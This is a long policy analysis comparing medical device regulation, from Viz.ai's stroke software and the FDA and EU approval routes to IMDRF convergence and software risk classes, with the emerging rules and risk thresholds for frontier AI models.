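# What Medical Device Regulation Can Teach the Harmonisation of Frontier AI Oversight

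## What do medical device regulators do, and what rules do frontier AI models face?

Medical device regulation governs when a company may sell a product for diagnosing, monitoring or treating patients, and what the company must do after the product is on sale. It covers bandages, X-ray machines, heart valves and a growing amount of software. Over about three decades, regulators in many countries have come to use many of the same methods. They sort products by risk, audit how manufacturers work, and control changes to software after its release. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at their time. They came under dedicated laws only recently, and the people who write and enforce those laws face some of the same problems as device regulators. Microsoft has published work on what AI testing could learn from older industries, and Aboy and Minssen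 examined medical devices in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. They observe that most developed countries regulate devices much as the US or the European Union does, so understanding those two systems is enough to understand most of the field.

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators that writes non-binding common guidance, gives the shared definition in its *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026). A device is any instrument, implant, software or similar article that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, provided it does not work mainly as a drug does. Two companies could therefore sell nearly the same code, one as a device and one not. The US Congress, for instance, has excluded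 software for running a hospital's administration or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Nearly everything a regulator does depends on the purpose the manufacturer states, which is called the product's "intended use", or "intended purpose" in EU law.

### One product, from claim to correction

In some strokes a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and faster treatment may limit the damage. In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company Viz.ai to market software, then called ContaCT and now Viz LVO, that looks for such blockages on CT scans. When the software finds a suspected blockage, it texts a stroke specialist, who may then see the case before the radiologist does.

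Viz.ai made only a limited claim for its stroke software. When the FDA announced its decision, it stressed that the software notifies a specialist but does not diagnose, and that the specialist must still review the images on a clinical workstation. That limited claim helped determine the software's risk class. The US has three classes, which the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sets out: class I for products with minimal potential for harm, such as an elastic bandage; class II for moderate risk; and class III for products that sustain life, sit inside the body or present an unreasonable risk of injury. The FDA put the stroke software in class II by an order of 13 February 2018, which the FDA (2020) later wrote into its regulations. The software's design helps to explain this classification. Under the rule for this product type, whose text FindLaw reproduces, the software may not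 remove any scan from the radiologist's queue, so if it misses a clot, someone still reads the scan in the usual way, but without the early alert.

As evidence, Viz.ai submitted a retrospective study of 300 CT images that compared the software with two trained neuroradiologists, along with clinical and real-world data showing that specialists could be notified sooner. This is limited evidence compared with a drug trial, but Viz.ai was also making a modest claim.

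The FDA attached conditions to the authorisation, which it calls special controls. Any company selling this type of software must test it by a protocol fixed in advance, with enough cases from important subgroups of patients and scanners to estimate performance in each. The label must describe the situations in which the software may fail. These conditions also apply to later products. When the FDA (2026) cleared a rival product, Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, to read an additional kind of CT scan, Aidoc reported that the software caught 81.4% of blockages and correctly passed over 85.5% of clear scans, against a threshold of 80% for each. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure reached down to 71.6%, so only the central estimate met the threshold. Only 38.4% of the alerts were right. Whether such results are acceptable depends on the intended use the manufacturer states. That rate of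 correct alerts would be alarming in a product that made diagnoses, but the FDA accepted it in one that asks a specialist to look sooner.

Manufacturers still have duties after a device is released. They must report injuries and certain malfunctions, and they must keep a quality management system, the documented procedures by which they design, test, release, monitor and correct their products. The regulator also monitors devices in use. In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about stroke triage software as a group, in a letter titled *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). Information from real-world use suggested that clinicians might not know what the software was for. Some products check only certain arteries, so a doctor who assumed that no alert meant a clear scan could miss a stroke.

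Viz.ai made a correction to Viz LVO that autumn. It added the names of the arteries that the software analyses to the stated indications, and put notices of the software's limits into the mobile app, according to the FDA clearance document republished by Innolitics, a consultancy. The FDA cleared the change on 21 October 2022, 22 days after receiving the submission. The algorithm did not change, and Viz.ai supplied no new performance data, only tests showing that the notices appeared. The same limits had applied to the earlier version but had not been shown on screen. Viz.ai did not cite the April letter in its summary, so a link between the letter and the change is a guess. When the product itself is at fault, the usual remedy is a recall. The company proposes a recall strategy, and the FDA reviews it, grades the hazard and monitors the result.

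### Who decides

In the US, the FDA decides whether a medical device can be marketed, and manufacturers apply through one of three main routes. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* distinguishes these routes by what the manufacturer has to show.

- In a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.
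- In a De Novo request, the manufacturer of a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, for which no predicate exists, asks the FDA to create a class for it.
- In premarket approval, the manufacturer of a high-risk device must prove safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence, without leaning on a comparison.

Viz.ai took the De Novo route in 2018, which created the predicate for its own 510(k) in 2022. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 1,450 AI-enabled devices have US marketing authorisation, most of them through 510(k). This is relevant to calls for an "FDA for AI" because the typical AI device reached the market by resembling an earlier one.

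In the EU, by contrast, the manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk device goes to a notified body, usually a private organisation, which a member state has designated to check products against the law. No public regulator authorises most devices before sale. The European Commission (2012) counted around 80 notified bodies under the device laws of the 1990s, and the regulation that has since replaced those laws keeps the arrangement. Manufacturers may choose any body with the right designation (European Commission, *Notified bodies*), and they pay for the service. The reliability of the checks therefore depends a good deal on how well member states supervise the bodies they designate.

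### How regulators work together

People use "convergence", "harmonisation", "mutual recognition" and "reliance" loosely, often for each other. They describe different degrees of commitment.

Convergence means that countries' rules become more alike while each country keeps its own law and makes its own decisions. Regulators converge, for example, when they draw on the same IMDRF guidance. Harmonisation is the deliberate adoption of common technical requirements, forms or standards. The IMDRF gives the example of the EU's CE mark. A device with the mark meets one set of requirements, and its maker may sell it in all 27 member states.

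Under mutual recognition, two authorities agree to accept each other's decisions or certificates with little or no further review. Britain and Australia have such an agreement for devices, in force since 1 January 2021 according to the TGA, the Australian regulator. Britain can accept Australian certificates under it, but the TGA says on an undated page, *Medical devices reforms*, that Australia's acceptance of British certificates is not yet operational.

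Reliance is a less demanding arrangement, in which one regulator gives weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, for example, offers a shortened review for a device that one of its chosen foreign regulators has already approved. The applicant must submit proof of that approval and a summary of the technical file, and the intended use must be essentially the same as the approved one. The authority may still request more information or refuse the application. The IMDRF treats recognition as the most complete form of reliance, in which the second regulator does almost no review of its own.

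### Locked and adaptive software

Locked software gives the same output for the same input until its manufacturer changes it, while adaptive software can change its own behaviour as it processes new data. The algorithm in Viz LVO is locked, and Aidoc trained its algorithm before hospitals used it.

Most devices described as "adaptive" change only when the manufacturer releases a new version, rather than learning from every patient they see. The manufacturer collects data, retrains the model and tests it before each release. US quality rules favour this pattern. When the FDA cleared the Aidoc product, it reminded the company that manufacturers must review, approve and document every design change, whether or not the change needs a fresh FDA review. That duty would be hard to meet with a model that updated itself while in use at a hospital.

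The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so the system is poorly suited even to changes made in releases. The agency generally asks for a new submission when a device changes significantly. In 2022, Congress loosened this by letting manufacturers agree certain changes with the FDA in advance, under a predetermined change control plan.

### The rules for frontier models in December 2026

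In the EU, the AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office began by sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first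 requests for information*.

A voluntary Code of Practice accompanies the chapter. Providers that sign and follow it can use it as evidence of compliance, while others must show compliance by other means. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, as opposed to models, have been delayed and will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

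In the US, the binding law on frontier AI comes from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws whose requirements *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law came first. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), it lets companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence for it and gives government bodies some power to check their claims. New York and Illinois followed that model.

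US federal measures have less force over developers. An executive order, such as the one of June 2026, is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot by itself create a new statute for private companies, and a later president can revoke it. The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments.

| Rule | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter | Binding on providers, with fines and market restrictions | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
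| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the chapter | Open to providers alongside the chapter |
| California's SB 53 | Binding state law | Passed in 2025; early in its implementation |
| New York's frontier AI law | Binding state law once its duties apply | Enacted |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Binding state law once its duties apply | Enacted |
| US executive order | Directs federal agencies | Issued in June 2026 |
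| White House accord | Voluntary commitments by companies | Agreed in September 2026 |

The EU chapter gives the AI Office strong powers over a model, but a provider does not need a certificate before releasing one, either from the Office or from any equivalent of the notified bodies that certify medical devices.

### Why the comparison is hard

A frontier model has no single intended use. The FDA could use Viz.ai's short statement of purpose to decide which risk class to consider, which patients belonged in the test set, what counted as a wrong answer and what the label had to warn about. The developer of a frontier model sells a product that writes software, summarises contracts and answers questions about chest pain, often to customers whose own products the developer has never seen. The developer can publish a list of forbidden uses, but that doesn't define what the model is for, so testers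 have no obvious place to start. Even a clear statement of purpose can't always prevent problems, since the FDA had to write its 2022 letter about products with very narrow purposes.

The other difficulty is that the developer may change the model at any time, for all users at once. This is also technically possible with some medical software. Viz.ai runs its algorithm on its own servers, and an engineer there could presumably replace it in an afternoon. But the company has a legal duty to control and document each change, and to go back to the FDA when a change is significant. The developer of a hosted frontier model mostly decides for itself when to make changes. When it replaces a version, every product that uses the model may behave differently the same day, including products whose makers tested them for safety the month before.

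## How did device regulators in different countries come to share rules?

Device regulators came to share rules by writing and publishing guidance together, which they have done since 1992. No treaty binds them to follow it, so each country's authorities decide how much of it to use.

### The Global Harmonization Task Force

In 1992, regulators and industry representatives from the US, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan set up the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF). A company selling the same infusion pump in all five markets had to prepare five sets of paperwork, answering overlapping but differently worded questions from five agencies. The task force's study groups worked on evidence before sale, reports of harm after sale, quality systems, the auditing of those systems and, later, clinical evidence.

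The task force's most influential text was probably the "essential principles", a list of requirements for every device. The benefits must outweigh the risks. A device sold as sterile must stay sterile, and one that measures something must be accurate enough for its purpose. The principles leave it to the manufacturer to show how its device meets them, usually by following a technical standard. Other study groups wrote model documents, such as a common outline for the technical file that a manufacturer shows to a regulator. A government that wanted a device law could take most of it from these texts, and Australia based its 2002 reform on the task force's model.

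Companies were founding partners of the task force. They knew how devices were made and would have to work under its guidance, but they also helped to approve that guidance. The membership was also narrow. Brazil and China had become large markets, but neither was a founder. In October 2011, regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Japan and the US met in Ottawa, together with the World Health Organization (WHO), to set up the IMDRF as a forum of regulators. The task force disbanded soon afterwards, but much of its work survives. Five of the 35 technical documents in the implementation report that the IMDRF (2026) published on 1 September are revisions of GHTF texts.

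### Members, observers and affiliates

The twelve regulators on the IMDRF's Management Committee are those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the UK and the US, according to *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance* (Pugh and Loh, 2026). China and Russia therefore have the same vote as the US, and a new member can join only if every existing member agrees. The IMDRF's operating procedures (2025) normally require a candidate to have spent three years as an official observer, attended every committee session and worked in at least half of the working groups.

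The official observers, which are Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the WHO, attend the closed sessions but do not vote. Below them are the affiliate members, regulators that attend open sessions and may join some of the drafting. There were 29 affiliates after the September 2025 meeting, at which the committee admitted Colombia, Ghana, Indonesia and the Philippines, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *IMDRF plans new PCCP guideline, adds new affiliates*. Counting all ranks, the forum grew from 17 members to 47 in four years, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. One participant, the Global Harmonization Working Party, which also works internationally on device rules, withdrew voluntarily.

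IMDRF's membership ranks give countries a reason to adopt its documents. A regulator that wants to become an affiliate must show that it has implemented IMDRF documents or has a detailed plan to do so, and must then report its progress every year. A regulator that wants to become an observer needs a device law that builds substantially on IMDRF and GHTF texts. The twelve members face less pressure, because each authority can decide whether to implement the documents.

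### From proposal to national rule

Members of any rank and the forum's industry group may propose new documents. If the committee approves the topic, it appoints a working group. Closed working groups, which handle confidential material, normally include only regulators, while open ones also admit companies and outside experts. Companies therefore help write some of the IMDRF's guidance, although they have no vote in the forum. For example, the IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* lists two trade associations, DITTA and GMTA, among the members of the software group, which Health Canada and the FDA co-chair.

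The working group circulates an early draft privately. The committee checks that the text keeps to the agreed scope and then posts it for public comment, generally for no more than three months. Once the group has dealt with the comments and reached consensus, it sends the text back to the committee, which can approve it, return it or drop it. The IMDRF expects the process to take 18 to 24 months. Its document on predetermined change control plans took about 23 months, from the assignment in September 2024 to publication on 6 August 2026. The consultation drew 143 comments, but from only ten stakeholders.

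Publishing an IMDRF document does not change any country's law. The clearest example of what happens next is N10, the IMDRF's 2013 document on key definitions for software. Regulators had been using several overlapping terms for software with a medical purpose. The working group chose "software as a medical device", meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. The definition covers Viz LVO but not the code that runs an infusion pump.

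The IMDRF consulted on a draft definition of "software as a medical device" in 2013 and published the final version, known as N10, that December. The same working group then used the term in documents on risk categories (2014), quality management (2015) and clinical evaluation (2017). National regulators adopted the term more slowly. The FDA issued the clinical evaluation document as its own guidance in December 2017, and Health Canada built its software guidance around the N10 definition in December 2019. In October 2019, EU authorities had published guidance with a wider term, "medical device software", which also covers software that drives hardware.

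By September 2026, nine of the twelve members reported that they had fully implemented N10, while Australia, South Korea and the UK reported that they had partly implemented it. The EU counts itself among the nine even though it uses a different term, so "implemented" means, at most, that the regulators work with the same concepts. The EU seems to have influenced the working group in turn, since the group put the EU's wider term into the title of its next document, in 2025.

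### How much have members adopted?

The IMDRF counts a document as fully implemented only if a regulator follows all its relevant elements, concepts and principles, but members grade themselves. Counting each document once for each member, the twelve members report full implementation in just over half of the possible cases. No document is fully implemented by all twelve.

| Member | Documents fully implemented, out of 35 |
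|---|---|
| EU | 30 |
| Switzerland | 28 |
| Singapore | 24 |
| China | 23 |
| Australia | 22 |
| US | 21 |
| Brazil | 20 |
| South Korea | 17 |
| Russia | 13 |
| Canada | 12 |
| Japan | 9 |
| UK | 2 |

A regulator can score low without having diverged from the shared rules. The UK reports that it has partly implemented another 20 documents. Brazil, Canada and Singapore lose a few points because they consider the documents on outside bodies that review devices not applicable to them. Still, Canada and Japan, which helped found the harmonisation effort in 1992, now rank below China.

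IMDRF members have adopted shared vocabulary most widely. Ten of the twelve fully use its codes for adverse events, which label what went wrong with a device and what happened to the patient. China and Russia use them in part. Ten members have also fully adopted the definitions for clinical evidence. Fewer have adopted the documents that would require them to exchange information or change their forms. Five have fully implemented the common data set for exchanging adverse event records with other regulators, while China and Russia have not implemented it at all. Five have fully adopted the common table of contents for applications. The EU, Japan, Australia, Switzerland and the UK have not, so a manufacturer applying in those markets can't count on reusing its file unchanged.

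Risk classes and evidence requirements also still differ. At the September 2025 meeting, Al-Faruque reported, members were still discussing their different interpretations of risk classification, especially for digital health products and laboratory tests. Both the US and the EU let a manufacturer support an application by comparing its device with a similar one, but a comparison that is enough in the US can fall short in the EU. In a US 510(k) submission, the similar device, called the predicate, may well be a competitor's. In the EU, the manufacturer must show technical, biological and clinical equivalence and have sufficient access to the other device's data. A pending reform would keep those requirements but drop the need for a contract with the other manufacturer, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.

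### Using another regulator's work

Reliance can save effort even where two countries' rules still differ. Singapore's shortened review is one example, and Britain has gone further with the EU. Since leaving the single market, Britain has continued to admit devices that carry the CE mark, so a notified body on the continent does the main assessment for many products. Manufacturers must still register their devices with the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and those based abroad must appoint a responsible person in the UK. Since June 2025 they have also had to follow British rules on monitoring devices in use. In 2024 the MHRA proposed similar reliance routes for devices approved in Australia, Canada and the US.

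The relying regulator still has several responsibilities. As in Singapore, it has to confirm that the product and its intended use match what the other authority approved. It also has to deal with whatever goes wrong in its own hospitals. Even confirming the match takes some care with software, because the manufacturer may have released several versions since the foreign approval.

The IMDRF set out its advice on reliance in the playbook of February 2026. By September, four members reported full implementation: Australia, Brazil, the EU and Singapore. The UK reported no implementation, although it relies on foreign assessments every day. This is probably more because the document is new than because the UK is reluctant, since the IMDRF estimates that a regulator may need at least a year to implement a new text. A regulator that wants to rely on others also needs a way to choose them. The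 WHO has a scheme for listing regulators that meet its standards, and at the IMDRF's March 2026 meeting it presented a policy document extending the scheme to medical devices.

### The EU lays a second law over devices

The EU has adopted more IMDRF documents than any other member, but it has also created the largest new difference between members' rules. Its AI Act of 2024 covers AI in every sector, including medicine. Under the Act, an AI system is "high-risk" if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. According to Solicitors Journal, nearly all medical device software in the EU is in class IIa or above, and outside organisations called notified bodies assess those classes. AI software for diagnosis is therefore usually high-risk under the AI Act, even if device law puts it in the second-lowest class.

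The two laws also use different terms for the parties involved. Device law refers to manufacturers and users, while the AI Act refers to providers and deployers (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026, *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*). A deployer is not the same as a user, because it may be an entire hospital. Chakraborty and Setty regard the laws as complementary, with device law covering clinical safety and the AI Act adding matters such as bias, transparency and human oversight. But they found the risk classes hard to match, so they drew their own flowchart for manufacturers.

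The EU amended the AI Act before most of these duties took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026 and made these changes for devices:

- The high-risk duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- If a manufacturer already had a type of device on the market before the cut-off date, it can go on selling that type without new certification while the design stays the same. A significant design change brings in all the duties.
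- The definition of a safety component is narrower. It leaves out AI used solely for convenience, automation, performance or quality control where safety is not involved. AI whose failure would endanger health still counts.
- By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because device law already gives equal or better protection.
- Notified bodies for devices may assess the AI requirements too, if the authorities have checked their competence for it. They must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can use a single application for both laws where device law provides for one.
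- Manufacturers may test high-risk AI devices in real-world conditions before sale, subject to safeguards.

The cut-off rule matters most for software, because a manufacturer may lose an exemption by improving its algorithm.

The regulation kept medical devices in the AI Act's main regime. The Act lists product laws in two groups. Products in Section A must meet the Act's requirements directly, while for those in Section B the EU writes similar requirements into the product's own law. In March 2026, the European Parliament proposed moving products from Section A to Section B, according to IPN's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final text moved only machinery. Device manufacturers must therefore still comply with both the AI Act and device law, except for any duties the Commission decides to limit.

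A separate reform of EU device law, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, could change that. It would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, so that manufacturers have one framework to follow. Several governments supported the idea, according to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Some also wanted to expand the powers the proposal would give the Commission to set AI requirements for devices. The proposal also contains a new section on international convergence and reliance. Most governments favoured its aim, but they reminded the Commission of the Council's own powers in the area.

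None of this is law yet. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. The member states adopted their negotiating position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Parliament and the member states must still agree on a common text. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing organisations, warned that the member states' version would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members are paid for such checks, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they also know better than most what the checks find.

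### What drove convergence?

Device companies wanted shared rules to reduce trade costs, and they helped to found the GHTF. They still make the same case. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) argues that reliance reduces duplication and lowers costs, and calls for the EU to become a full member of the programme under which one quality audit serves several countries. But trade costs do not explain well which shared rules regulators adopted. A common format for applications ought to be among the most useful documents for exporters, yet the EU and Japan have gone years without adopting it.

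Regulators in different countries also oversee the same suppliers. If a pump fails in Toronto, hospitals in Madrid may own the same model. Shared suppliers could help explain the wide use of the adverse event codes, which let a manufacturer or regulator recognise the same fault in reports from different places. Pugh and Loh note that Brazil now requires a code in the initial reports that hospitals and users submit. This explanation fits less well with the slow adoption of the data set for exchanging records, which would be the most direct way to warn another regulator.

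Scandals had a more mixed effect. In 2010, French authorities found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although a German notified body had certified its quality system. The scandal came too late to explain a process that began in 1992, but it added to the pressure for the EU's current device regulations. According to MedTech Dive, the EU adopted these in 2017 because of safety problems and thin data under the old laws. The EU wrote the stricter rules alone, and they proved hard to carry out. By October 2025, it had designated only 51 notified bodies under them, compared with about 80 before. It has extended the transition to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class, and the Council has acknowledged shortages and withdrawals of critical devices.

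Even so, the scandal may have helped convergence indirectly. A legislature rewriting its device law can incorporate ready-made common documents, such as the IMDRF's 2013 guidance on giving each device a unique identifier, which the EU has fully implemented. Countries that keep an older law have to add them piece by piece. This might explain why the EU scores 30 and Japan 9, although this is a guess based on the dates, and regulators may also differ in how generously they grade themselves.

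A shortage of reviewers probably explains reliance better than the other causes. A small agency can't employ specialists in heart valves, insulin pumps and stroke software, so it gains a lot from an assessment that a larger agency has already done. The IMDRF's recent growth fits this explanation, since most of its members are now affiliates, which have no vote but receive guidance they could hardly have written alone. Large regulators have less to gain from each other's reviews. The FDA takes part in almost everything the IMDRF does, but it says it has only partly implemented the reliance playbook, and a manufacturer with a CE mark still has to apply to the FDA before selling most higher-risk devices in the US.

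## How are devices sorted by risk, and can general-purpose models be sorted too?

Device regulators sort products into a few classes so that the most hazardous ones get the most scrutiny. The class depends mainly on the use the manufacturer intends and how much harm the product could do, and it determines what the manufacturer must do before and after sale. Legislators have begun to sort frontier models too, mostly by how much computation went into training them, but a model without a single intended use is harder to classify.

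### Device classes in the international model, the US and the EU

The GHTF's *Principles of Medical Devices Classification* (2012) sets out an international model with four classes.

| Class | Hazard | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Bandages, tongue depressors |
| B | Low to moderate | Hypodermic needles, suction equipment |
| C | Moderate to high | Lung ventilators, bone fixation plates |
| D | High | Heart valves, implantable defibrillators |

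A manufacturer classifies its own device using 17 published rules. The class depends on factors such as whether the device enters the body and for how long, whether it delivers drugs or radiation, and whether it touches the heart. If several rules apply, the device takes the highest resulting class. The manufacturer records its reasons and can ask the regulator to settle a doubtful case. For devices in the higher classes, the manufacturer may have to let an independent auditor examine its design process, submit its technical file for review, and keep testing the device after sale.

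Regulators usually call a scheme like this "risk-based", but the GHTF considers that a misnomer. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and the classification rules are based only on the potential for harm. Regulators account for probability afterwards by adjusting how much evidence they require. They might require more if the technology is immature or the user has no medical training. This order makes sense because, before a product has any history, the severity of a harm is much easier to judge than its probability.

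The three US classes, which run from elastic bandages to life-sustaining implants, differ slightly because they depend partly on which safeguards are available, as well as on the hazard. A device belongs in class II if special controls, like the testing and labelling conditions the FDA attached to the stroke software, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective.

The EU sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, taking account of their intended purpose and inherent risks, according to the *Guidance on Classification of Medical Devices* (2021) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member state representatives. Software has its own provision, Rule 11, reproduced by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. Under this rule, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It rises to class IIb if those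 decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Even class IIa requires a notified body, and the Johner Institute warns that the rule could further weaken Europe's capacity for innovation.

### The IMDRF's matrix for software

Most of the general device rules concern energy, tissue and time spent in the body, so they are of little use for classifying software that only provides information. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), known as N12, proposes classifying software by how serious the patient's condition is and what people will do with the software's output. Together, these factors place the software in one of four categories, of which IV has the highest impact.

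| Role of the software's output | Patient in critical condition | Patient in serious condition | Patient in non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

Software counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by triaging patients or detecting early signs of disease. It informs clinical management if it offers options or background that will not trigger action soon. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious decline. In a serious condition, accuracy still matters a great deal, but there is normally time to notice a mistake.

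A small change in the manufacturer's claim can change the category. Software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV, but software that photographs the lesion and monitors its growth, to supplement the doctor's other information, is in category III. The IMDRF also counts a serious condition as critical if lay people will use the software without a specialist's support. When a manufacturer claims several uses, the software takes the highest category among them.

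N12 has no legal force as a classification, and it omits a good deal by design. How the software works does not affect its category, so a simple published formula and an opaque neural network with the same stated use get the same category.

The IMDRF returned to these omissions in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81. The new document supplements the matrix without replacing it. It also covers software inside hardware devices, which N12 excluded, and asks manufacturers to describe several further features:

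- **Autonomy:** At one end, a doctor considers every output before acting. At the other, the output affects treatment and nobody intervenes.
- **Explainability:** Users may be able to follow the software's logic fully, partly or not at all.
- **Change:** The software may update itself, or the manufacturer or user may control each update. An update may reach a single patient, one clinic or every country at once.

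Experts have no agreed method for estimating how likely software is to fail, so in N81 the IMDRF suggests assuming that it will (a probability of 1) and working out what would follow. It also wants manufacturers to categorise software before taking any safeguards into account.

But the IMDRF did not build these features into a new matrix. It declined to prescribe a single "correct" category for any device because authorities have different philosophies and legal obligations. N81 is therefore more useful for describing a product than for deciding how strictly to regulate it.

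### The stroke software under four schemes

Viz.ai's stroke software, which alerts a specialist to a suspected blockage, comes out differently depending on the scheme.

| Scheme | Class of the stroke software | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GHTF model | Probably C, second highest of four | It helps to detect disease in patients who are in immediate danger |
| N12 matrix | III, second highest of four | It triages patients in a critical condition |
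| US | II, middle of three | Special controls can manage its risk |
| EU Rule 11 | IIb or III, the top two of four | It depends on how much weight the alert has in the doctor's decision |

The first two schemes give equivalent answers, but for different reasons. Under N12, Viz.ai's limited claim keeps its software in a lower category. If the company had claimed to diagnose strokes for treatment decisions, the software would have matched the IMDRF's first example of category IV. Under the GHTF's rules, the same limited claim makes little difference, because a device "intended for diagnosis" includes any active device that supplies information for detecting illness.

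The EU answer is the least certain. Read literally, Rule 11 points to class III, since a wrong decision about a blocked brain artery can kill or permanently disable a patient. However, the alert affects only how soon a specialist looks, and a radiologist reads every scan anyway. A manufacturer could therefore argue for class IIb, which seems the more sensible reading. Member states address such questions in the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025), but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

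The US and EU classifications don't correspond exactly because the two systems have different numbers of classes, but the software sits in the middle of one and at or near the top of the other. If regulators with decades of experience can differ this much over a product with one narrow use, we shouldn't expect a scheme for frontier models to give a single obvious answer.

### Sorting models by computation, capability or use

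Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

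Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why legislators liked training compute as a measure. For several years, developers reliably got better models by using more computation and data. Regulators could therefore estimate roughly how capable a model would be before training, and confine the rules to a few large companies that could afford to comply. But compute is only a proxy for danger, so sorting models by it is a bit like assigning a heart valve to a risk class by what it cost to develop.

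Developers themselves sort models by what they can do in tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies share the use of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. Developers commonly set thresholds for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for autonomy, such as the ability to carry out AI research without people. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, Google DeepMind looked for the levels at which a model would pose heightened risk "without additional mitigations". The IMDRF likewise recommends considering the hazard of device software before its safeguards.

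These thresholds are weak because the developer writes them, runs the tests and interprets the results. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after its Astra model neared the threshold for critical cyber risk. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold when it learns more about a real model, but a device manufacturer can't change the risk classes when its own product is about to move into a higher one.

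Sorting by use comes closest to device law. The AI Act, for example, has stricter rules for AI systems that help run critical infrastructure or determine who gains access to education. Those rules apply to particular applications, but many of the abilities that worry governments come with the underlying model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI oversight, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

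### Proposals for common hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would replace the developers' separate thresholds with one public scale. It is a policy outline without legal force and lists no author, sponsor or bill number. Its three-part plan differs from the six principles in a similarly titled framework that Senator Maria Cantwell released in October 2026 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

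Under the proposal, several federal bodies would set the hazard levels together. They include NIST (the national standards institute), the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would come with required safeguards. The precedents are the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, and federal examiners inside the companies would check whether the safeguards match each model's risk.

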